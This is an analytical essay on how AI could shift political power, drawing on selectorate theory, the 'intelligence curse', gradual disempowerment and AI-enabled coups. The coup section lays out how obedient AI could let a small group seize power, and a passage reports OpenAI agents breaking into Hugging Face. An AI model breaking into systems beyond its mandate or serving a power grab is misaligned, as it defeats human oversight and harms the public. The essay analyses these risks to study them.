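The argument that AI companies can capture governments rests less on elections than on lobbying and officials' reliance on the companies. Lobbyists talk to officials every week between elections, often about technical details that few voters follow. Officials need the companies' information to write rules, and may come to need the companies' AI systems to do their own work. A company that mainly wants to avoid regulation can succeed just by keeping a bill from passing.

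The case that governments can command companies starts with legal powers that companies lack, such as the power to fine, ban and imprison. No competitor could have done to Anthropic what the June order did. Data centers also can't be moved to another country quickly, so a government has more power over an AI company than over a firm that owns only software. Politicians who want to keep their seats also now have reason to fear voters more than AI donors.

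Governments have found it easier to give orders to one company than to write rules for all of them. The US government gave orders to Anthropic but reached a voluntary agreement with the industry as a whole. This discretion also gives companies a strong reason to seek the government's favour. If an official can switch off one company's product and leave its rivals alone, a friendly relationship with that official may help the company more than helping an ally win a seat in Congress.

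## Whether displaced professionals would become a political opposition

When Americans turned against data centres in 2026, they cited concerns such as the environment and their quality of life more than the loss of professional jobs. Few professionals had lost work to AI by then, so nobody has yet seen how a large group of displaced professionals would behave. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from earlier technologies.

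### Who blocks a new technology

People who lose money because of a new technology rarely manage to stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain why in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*. Groups without political power can't block a technology, however much they lose, and groups whose power is secure don't need to, because they can allow it and tax whoever profits. Successful resistance therefore comes from "political losers", groups that have power and expect the technology to take it away.

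In their model, a ruling group earns T from being in power and Π from the old technology. Blocking the new technology costs C, and the group then stays in power with probability q. If it lets the technology in, it loses Π and stays in power with probability s, which is no higher than q. While in power, it can collect R in taxes from the new producers. It blocks the technology if

$$(q-s)T + \Pi - sR > C$$

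Suppose power is worth $100 million to the group, its old profits are $20 million, the technology would bring it $40 million in tax revenue if it stays in power, and blocking costs $10 million. If the group is certain to stay in power either way, blocking would leave it $20 million worse off even before that cost, so it lets the technology in even though its old business disappears. If the technology would cut its chance of staying in power from 90% to 50%, blocking is worth $40 million before the cost, so the group blocks it.

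Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why railways spread so unevenly. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, but the Russian empire had only 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Landowners in all four stood to lose from industrialisation. Those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power, while the Russian and Habsburg elites feared that economic change would bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and four cases are too few to test it properly. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they add that elites are also unlikely to block a technology when political competition is strong.

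On this theory, doctors are more likely than translators to resist AI successfully. Their licensing boards and strong associations give them control over medical work, and AI threatens that control. Translators may lose more work, but they have little power to resist. Most senior politicians are in the same position as the British landowners, as long as AI brings in tax revenue and they keep their seats.

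The theory also implies that professions have a reason to fight AI early, while they can still win. Compensating professionals could leave everyone better off than banning AI, but once they have lost their influence, nobody has to keep a promise to pay them. A profession that accepts AI in exchange for a future share of the profits therefore risks never receiving it.

### Artisans without votes and graduates with them

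The Luddites, skilled English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, lost out economically and had no political power. They and other workers petitioned Parliament, which ignored them. Frey and Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies* reports that the government sent 12,000 troops against the rioters, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's army in Spain and Portugal in 1808.

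Craftsmen resisted machines more successfully where they had influence. In The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey says Chinese guilds kept machines out of cotton and silk production until about 1900. In Aviva Investors' *The technology trap* (2019), he says European guilds once had similar power and monarchs usually took their side. British elites came to support mechanization partly because they feared Britain would fall behind its rivals, according to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*. Governments that see AI as a race between countries have the same reason to side with its developers.

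Unlike the Luddites, today's professionals can vote. Frey thinks this gives democracies a better chance to correct course, though not necessarily quickly. In early 2026 he told the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos that the gains from factories took about seven decades to reach most British people. He also said that the public in the late nineteenth-century US mobilised against monopolies and corruption and got new laws against both, but that this took several decades.

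Professionals also have skills and contacts that the Luddites lacked. The World Economic Forum's *Will job-stealing robots cause a human revolution?* (2017) predicted that a white-collar movement would organise effectively and win public sympathy. This prediction assumes that professionals would want the same thing, but a law partner who saves money by hiring fewer juniors benefits from the cuts that juniors would protest against.

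How people lose out also affects whether they can organise. The Luddites lost jobs they already had. O'Connor points out in *The AI problem we feared is not the AI problem we got* that layoffs today are low by historical standards, and that the problem is young people being unable to start their careers. A graduate who was never hired has no colleagues to organise with or employer to strike against.

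A graduate who can't find a professional job may not blame AI. Frey expects AI to help less experienced workers in poorer countries do professional work that Western workers do now. A Big Four accountant earns $76,000 in New York and $3,000 in Cairo. Since 2023, the Big Four have cut their UK graduate intakes by up to a third while hiring more people in India, Malaysia and the Philippines. A British graduate who isn't hired might therefore demand limits on outsourcing, which would do little to restrain AI companies.

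In the countries that gain this work, professionals have less reason to oppose AI. Frey cites a 2026 Ipsos survey in which 80% of respondents in India and 77% in Indonesia saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 38% in the US. He thinks the main reason is that AI competes with expensive experts in rich countries, while elsewhere it often provides expertise that people never had.

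### Turchin's argument about surplus graduates

Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, thinks displaced graduates are more dangerous to a government than displaced factory workers. He uses the term "elite overproduction" for when more people seek elite positions than there are positions. Some of the educated, ambitious people who miss out turn against the system. When ordinary people are also getting poorer, these "counter-elites" can organise discontent that would otherwise lead only to votes for populists. In an essay written after ChatGPT's release, Turchin predicted that AI would give society a huge destabilising shock over roughly a decade by taking jobs from people with advanced degrees.

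He worries most about lawyers, because a law degree is the surest route into American politics for anyone who isn't very rich. The US had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. During the 1990s, law graduates' starting salaries split into two groups. In 2020, about a quarter of reported salaries were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates in the lower group had borrowed $160,000 or more for their degree.

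Even a small loss of jobs could frustrate many more people. Suppose 100 graduates compete for 80 good jobs, so 20 miss out. If AI removes a tenth of the jobs, 28 miss out, an increase of 40%. But if ten people hear the bad news and decide not to apply, only 18 miss out, fewer than before. Turchin's argument therefore depends on students continuing to train for jobs that are disappearing. They probably will at first, because a law degree takes years and those already enrolled have paid for part of it.

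### Doubts about Turchin's argument

The rise in the number of lawyers doesn't prove that there are too many of them, since demand for legal work may have grown too. It seems to have grown in 2023–25, when the number of employed lawyers rose faster than employment overall. This doesn't fit easily with Turchin's prediction of a "vast army" of young people without prospects, although beginners can face a shortage of jobs even while the profession as a whole grows. Turchin also relies on a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, but that estimate measures exposure to automation, not expected job losses.

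A reader of the essay complained that its salary graph was old. Turchin replied that the newest data he had seen still had two peaks, and that the upper one had moved to higher salaries but was getting smaller. If so, fewer graduates are getting the best jobs, which supports his account of the competition for them but doesn't show that graduates who miss out are becoming rebels.

Another reader, Peter Mott, doubted that the US or Britain had enough angry young people for a revolt. Turchin agreed that the youth bulge had peaked in the late 2010s and that the most dangerous age group was now shrinking, but said other causes of instability mattered more.

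Mott also saw no shared vision of a better future that could unite the discontented. He quoted Jack Goldstone, whose research on revolutions Turchin uses. Goldstone later wrote that he had understated the role of ideology in starting revolutions. He argues that without a story that blames the rulers and promises something better, people in distress tend to protest separately. Displaced professionals could easily protest separately too, with designers demanding payment for the use of their work and paralegals demanding limits on what AI may draft.

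Turchin's method is also open to doubt. He points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers, but many ordinary politicians are too, so lawyers may simply be common among political leaders of every kind. A better test would compare how often societies with too many graduates broke down with how often other societies did. Turchin says that revolution or civil war is the usual outcome and refers to a historical database, but the essay doesn't give these figures. He also accepts that reform can prevent a breakdown, as it did in the US in the Progressive and New Deal eras, and suggests that the state could create jobs for surplus graduates.

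### Karp's forecast of who gains and who loses

In March 2026, Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told CNBC that AI reduces the economic power of "humanities trained, largely Democratic voters" (Munis, 2026, *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs*). He expects vocationally trained, working-class and often male voters to gain economic power instead.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech says the quiet part out loud*, the columnist Will Bunch accepts that Karp framed this more as a prediction than a wish, but thinks it reveals that technology billionaires would rather make degrees worthless than help working-class men get them. Women's share of US college enrolment has risen from under 47% in 1962 to nearly 60%, so women would lose most. Stephany (2026), in *AI’s disruption is a choice, not a forecast*, replies that the outcome depends on what companies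 and governments decide to build. He runs a company that sells AI tools to public services, so the future he recommends would also benefit his business.

Some employers disagree with Karp about humanities graduates. McKinsey's head, Bob Sternfels, says the consulting firm is looking more at liberal arts graduates because they may be more creative. This stated intention is weak evidence of how many of them McKinsey will hire.

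Karp is right that educated workers are more exposed. *Who is Afraid of AI?* (Tang, 2026) lists construction labourers and nursing aides among the least exposed occupations, and data analysts, software developers and translators among the most exposed. But two of those three exposed jobs are technical, which suggests that exposure depends more on whether people work at a desk than on whether they studied history or engineering.

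The pattern by sex is also less clear than Karp suggests. Most nursing aides are women, and most software developers are men. The clerical jobs that have declined most in the US are held mainly by women, but few of them require a humanities degree. AI could therefore hurt many women other than the graduates Karp has in mind, while leaving many women in care work largely unaffected.

Graduates in the US lean Democratic, so his claim about voters is plausible with respect to education. But these groups don't vote the same way in every election. Donald Trump won men by double digits in 2024, but CBS News (2026) found that they split almost evenly in November 2026. Graduates who lose income can also still vote, and might vote more angrily.

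Vocationally trained workers would not necessarily gain. Electricians' work may be safe from AI, but their customers include office workers, who will spend less if their pay falls. Some office workers may also retrain as electricians and compete for the same jobs.

### What people threatened by AI want from politics

So far, the professionals most exposed to AI seem to fear it less than people with low incomes do. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll that Frey cites, 60% of Americans with household incomes over $200,000 thought AI would do them more good than harm day to day, compared with 26% of those with household incomes below $50,000. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports a similar gap at work. About 40% of workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. In Turchin's terms, people with low incomes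 are discontented, but most of the professionals who might lead them still expect to benefit.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* combines observational and experimental data from Western Europe and finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. These are the politics of people who expect to do well, and they could change if exposure led to job losses. Exposure is also a poor measure of the threat to jobs, because many well-paid occupations with high exposure are still growing.

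In a representative survey in Great Britain, 24% of workers expected to lose from AI, 10% expected to gain, and about two thirds expected neither. The expected winners and losers supported redistribution to a similar degree, but disagreed about immigration and about investment in education and training. If AI's losers don't want more redistribution than its winners do, it may be hard to build a movement around sharing AI's profits.

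An online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK got a different result. Participants who were directly exposed to generative AI felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more. Even so, they supported progressive social policy more strongly and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers think these participants were more worried about society than about themselves. If that is right, support for redistribution could grow before many professionals lose their jobs. But this kind of experiment can't show whether the change lasts until an election.

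Losing status may matter more to professionals than losing money. Frey told Radio Davos that many knowledge workers are not prepared for the loss of status if AI makes it easy for less skilled people to do their work. *What is Work For?* (2026), which covers four countries, offers some support. How threatened people felt by AI was more strongly related to how they judged its political effects among those who work for status (coefficients of 0.18 to 0.34 in size, depending on income) than among those who see work mainly as a transaction (at most 0.11). However, status-driven people who felt threatened were not clearly more likely to vote for populists. The estimates for two subgroups were 0.12 and 0.05, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.11, so both could be due to chance.

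The clearest evidence that automation changes votes comes from industrial robots. Frey and Rahbari cite a finding that in 2016 Trump made his largest gains over Mitt Romney's 2012 result in communities that had adopted more robots. In Sweden, the radical right did better where stable jobs were at higher risk of automation. Frey and Rahbari also cite a 2017 Pew survey in which 85% of Americans supported policies limiting machines to hazardous work.

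These results may not carry over to professionals. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?* notes that robots mainly affected the middle-skilled working class, while AI may take over cognitive tasks. Robots were also concentrated in a few places, with more in Michigan than in the entire American West. When a factory town loses its main employer, everyone there notices, and in a swing state the residents' votes can decide a presidential election. Many professionals live in large cities that already vote heavily for one party, so the same party may win even if they switch their votes.

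People who dislike AI may still vote on other issues. In the CBS exit polls, majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial to their vote in 2026. A professional who has lost her job to AI may also vote on the cost of living, because rising prices will hurt her more than they did when she was employed.

### The letter from AI companies' employees

AI researchers are in a much stronger position than most professionals, because few people can replace them and companies compete to hire them. In July 2026 many of them made a joint political demand. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it appeared on 28 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August.

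According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. Its signers wanted the government involved because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes, each company therefore has a reason to carry on even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

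Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that the company hoped to contribute to work on the necessary tools. The signers were not displaced workers defending their pay, although slowing automated AI research might also protect their jobs.

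That public commitment from OpenAI is the letter's clearest achievement. It is hard to credit the letter with much more, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and later said the industry might have to slow down. The White House accord in September did not provide the tools the letter had requested for slowing development.

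TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies signed an earlier letter urging their employers to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military AI. OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon. Its employees had more success when they objected to the campaign against Alex Bores, after which Greg Brockman withheld his second donation. Withholding the donation cost OpenAI nothing, whereas refusing the Pentagon would have lost the company a customer and risked the treatment that Anthropic received.

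A strike by a few hundred key researchers could do far more damage than a letter, but AI may weaken that threat. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so researchers may have more bargaining power now than later.

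## Whether rulers and owners would still need professionals

AI researchers can threaten to strike only while their employers need them. Political leaders also depend on people who can refuse to work for them, such as officials, soldiers and engineers. This gives leaders a practical reason to share money and influence, whether or not they believe in democracy. AI that could do this work would weaken that reason.

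### Why leaders share power

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists developed a well-known theory of this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their "selectorate theory" assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in power, and that each needs the support of W people to do so. These supporters come from the selectorate, the larger group of S people who have some say in who rules. In a democracy, W is roughly the number of votes needed to win, while a dictator may need only some generals, officials and businesspeople.

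Suppose a leader has revenue R to hand out. A challenger could promise all of it to his own W supporters, but someone who defects to him has only a W/S chance of being one of them. On average, defecting is therefore worth

$$\frac{W}{S}\times\frac{R}{W}=\frac{R}{S}$$

The leader has to give each supporter slightly more than this and can keep the rest.

Suppose a country has revenue of $100 million and a selectorate of 1,000, so each supporter costs about $100,000. A leader who needs 500 of them would have to pay out $50 million. He can save money by instead spending $20 million on hospitals worth $100,000 to each person, which also benefit the people whose support he doesn't need. If AI takes over the work of 450 supporters, paying the other 50 costs only $5 million, so the leader has no reason to fund the hospitals, although the country is as rich as before.

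But the remaining 50 may each demand more money. If only 100 people know how to run the AI systems, the leader has to choose his supporters from among them. S is then 100 and each supporter costs $1 million. The total is $50 million again, but it is shared among a tenth as many people. Rulers could therefore need far fewer professionals but depend heavily on those they keep, until AI can run the systems too.

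The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that senior figures in dictatorships often owe their posts to experience or competence, so they could keep those posts under a new leader. They can therefore demand more than the formula implies. AI that matched their competence would remove this advantage.

People can vote whether or not rulers and owners need their work, so anyone who argues that AI threatens democracies has to explain how voters could lose influence while elections continue, or how a leader could ignore the results.

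Earlier technologies also changed how many people rulers needed. Drago and Laine, who proposed the idea of pyramid replacement, give the example of the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze weapons were so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors had them, while iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies. Power then spread to more people, and economic inequality fell.

### The intelligence curse

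Drago and Laine expect AI to have the opposite effect from iron. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's power by voting or revolting. A state funded by its citizens' taxes gains from good schools, reliable courts and a safety net that lets people take risks. Silicon Valley companies offer free meals and laundry to compete for engineers.

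If AI did almost all work, the state would get its money from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems. Educating people would no longer raise its revenue, so it would spend less on schools and welfare. People without jobs would have little bargaining power to object to this. A state that taxed AI heavily to support everyone could also fall behind states that didn't. Businesses would lose customers, but they could still sell land, energy and computing power to each other and to governments.

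Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

Most states are still far from this situation. Corporate taxes of all kinds provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. The other 88.5% included taxes on work, purchases and property. People pay for many of their purchases out of their wages, so taxes on purchases also depend partly on work.

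Drago and Laine suggest treating a revenue mix like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a warning sign. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in Congo. The sign isn't very informative, since Norway and Congo are very different despite having almost the same share. Norway has saved over $300,000 per person in its oil fund, while almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

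### What oil states show

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison, because both were very poor when their long-serving autocrats took power in the 1970s. Both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the rate fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

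The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences by the threats rulers face. Rulers who fear a revolt spend money on welfare, and others mostly enrich themselves. Resource income therefore doesn't determine how a state treats its people. But the explanation supports the idea that rulers look after people who can threaten them. Drago and Laine fear that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts hopeless. A ruler who once bought off his people could then go back to repressing them.

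A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and had little corruption and a well-functioning civil service. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, but doubt that many countries can build them in time. The most capable AI models come mainly from the US, which was a democracy long before it had AI, and China, which is not a democracy.

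Norway is still only a partial counterexample. It needs its citizens to teach, build and collect taxes, and it gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Even a dictator with plenty of oil needs people to pump it and protect him, so no oil state can show how a government would behave if it needed nobody. Saudi Arabia also has a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and it has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time. AI doesn't run out in this way, so a government that relies on it has no such reason to prepare for a future without it.

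The hardest part of the argument to defend, especially for democracies, is that a weaker incentive to provide for people would lead to actual neglect. Selectorate theory itself predicts that a government which needs millions of votes will provide public services, even if many voters have no job. Courts can still stop a government, as one did when it temporarily blocked the US government's measures against Anthropic.

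*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that elections could be too infrequent to matter if AI changed society very fast, and that lobbying and misinformation could also distort them. This argument depends on the change being fast, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to adopt a powerful technology, which would give voters many elections to respond.

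AI researchers are unsure how long it will take before machines can do all human work. In a 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Slow adoption would delay the intelligence curse without removing the incentive behind it. Drago and Laine want to extend the period in which people are still useful, because political change takes time.

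### Gradual disempowerment

In the intelligence curse, rulers and owners get what they want at everyone else's expense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that rulers and owners could lose control too, without anyone planning it.

One argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. In the US, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income, so companies have to make things that people want and can afford. Officials can apply a harsh rule leniently, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. People use some of this influence deliberately, as when they vote or strike. Much of it comes from being needed, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

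Competition then pushes people out, because a company that has staff check every decision falls behind a rival that lets AI decide. Armies and governments face the same pressure. Students stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people who could take it back. Companies that profit from these changes use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next change easier. In the end politicians still pass the laws, but AI advises them on which ones to pass, drafts the text and tells them what existing law means. Bank staff who pass on a loan decision made by software are already in a similar position, on a small scale. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

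If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people who can't find work won't go hungry, but they will depend on the state for money when it no longer needs their taxes. That leaves them in a weaker position if it cuts their rights.

Property might protect people better than state payments, because someone with enough shares doesn't need a job or a benefit. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between people losing influence while staying well off and people no longer being able to afford necessities. Owning property could keep people able to afford necessities even as they lose influence. Suppose households own half of all wealth and their half grows by 5% a year, while the other half, controlled by AI-run companies, grows by 15%. After 20 years, households would be 2.7 times as rich, but their share of all wealth would have fallen from 50% to 14%.

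Something like this happened to England's landed aristocracy. In an essay cited by Kulveit and colleagues, Beren Millidge points out that the aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution although they had started out owning far more. Families who kept their estates could still live comfortably, but people in an AI economy might not be able to if AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy, or if governments stopped protecting the property of people who could no longer defend it.

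The weakest part of the argument is its explanation of why leaders couldn't take control back. A chief executive who sees her company's AI making bad decisions can give it new instructions, as long as it obeys. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that she would then lose to a rival who interferes less. That answer holds only if competition is intense almost everywhere. A company without rivals could keep people making decisions even if they were slower, and so could governments that had agreed on common limits. Concentrated power could therefore reduce the risk that leaders lose control to AI while increasing the risk that they abuse their power.

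Slow adoption is a weaker objection to this argument than to the intelligence curse, because this argument doesn't require sudden change. Voters would have time to react, but they might not see a reason to, since the economy could be growing, crime falling and public services improving.

### Deliberate seizure of power

A small group could also use AI to take power on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this possibility, and 80,000 Hours considers it alongside slower ways that power could become concentrated.

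Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to seize a government needs soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside. Suppose each person who knows about such a plan has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plan involving 1,000 people would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000), while one involving ten would stay secret about 90% of the time. If AI did the work of the other 990 and obeyed the group, an important protection against such plans would be gone.

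The group could come from a government, an army or an AI company. It might be very hard to remove, because a general strike has no effect on a regime that doesn't need workers, and AI could keep following a dictator's wishes after his death.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and capable AI alone wouldn't change that. Governments or armies would first have to hand critical jobs to AI, and the AI would have to obey a few people instead of the law. A coup would also require that nobody with comparable AI be able to notice and intervene in time. This last condition seems the hardest to meet, because most people who are powerful today would lose from someone else's takeover. Generals, judges, billionaires and rival companies would all have a reason to resist.

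AI capabilities also spread, and open-weight models are about half a year behind the leading models. But that gap could widen a lot if a company's AI greatly speeds up its own development. The company might also have far more computing power than its opponents, which would let it run many more copies of its models.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, anyone planning to rely on such agents has reason to worry that they might do something other than what they were told. This protection against plots weakens as developers get better at making AI do what they want, so the same research that makes AI safer for the public would also make it more useful to a would-be dictator.

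### AI as a persuader

Leaders have less need to share power with people they can easily persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first published in June and later extended) tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. The table shows how many points the human persuaders added to participants' agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

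| Human persuaders | Points they added | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

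AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

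In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

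These results are weak evidence that a ruler could persuade a country to give up its rights. The participants had signed up for a study and typically chatted for about 14 minutes, while a voter can close the window after one message. Opposing campaigns can also use the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even then, the AI company could favor one side, because it decides which positions its models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

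The study is better evidence that campaigns will need fewer people. Talking to a million voters for 14 minutes each takes about 233,000 hours, which is a week's work for more than 5,800 full-time canvassers. Canvassers who find the message repellent can quit or talk to a journalist, but a campaign that uses AI doesn't have to hire them. So far the evidence covers only text conversations, not those on the doorstep or between people who know each other.

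### Safeguards and their limits

80,000 Hours suggests giving the best AI to everyone when that is safe, and otherwise to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Legislators could then check a minister's claims with a model as good as the one the minister used. This would make it harder for one branch of government or one company to outmatch the institutions meant to control it. It wouldn't help much if these institutions all used the same company's model and that model was biased towards that company. It also wouldn't stop legislators from gradually relying on AI instead of their own judgement.

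Outside auditors can test whether a model secretly favours a person or a company, which could stop a takeover that depends on hidden loyalties. But an audit can't stop a leader who openly has a model built to obey him. How useful an audit is also depends on what auditors are allowed to see and publish, as Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence showed.

Governments could also require that people, rather than AI, make certain decisions. Among the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, this one most directly addresses the problem that selectorate theory describes, because it keeps people who can refuse orders in the army, the courts and the tax office. But the more expense or delay such a rule causes, the more reason everyone has to get around it. For example, an officer might approve a thousand AI decisions a day without really making any of them. Countries without the rule could also pull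 ahead, so it would probably need an international agreement.

Broad ownership would protect people's income better than their influence. If Norway paid out 4% of its fund every year, each Norwegian would get about $12,000, which would help a lot but wouldn't replace a professional's salary. A government-controlled fund also leaves people dependent on the government. Giving people shares in their own names avoids this, but those who need money may sell them. Drago and Laine warn that fast economic change can concentrate ownership, as it did in Russia in the 1990s, when a few oligarchs took over much of the economy.

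Drago and Laine would prefer to spread AI itself, through open models and tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. They don't expect this to work forever, but it would give companies and governments a reason to keep investing in people for longer. It would also give more people dangerous abilities, so Drago and Laine want better defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks first, partly because a disaster would make voters more willing to put AI under the control of a few people.

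Some safeguards against one group seizing power could help another group do so. Stricter government control of AI companies, for example, makes a power grab harder for company executives but easier for government officials. Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't have this drawback, because it can cover both company and government employees. But it works only if people planning an abuse of power still need employees who would find out about it.
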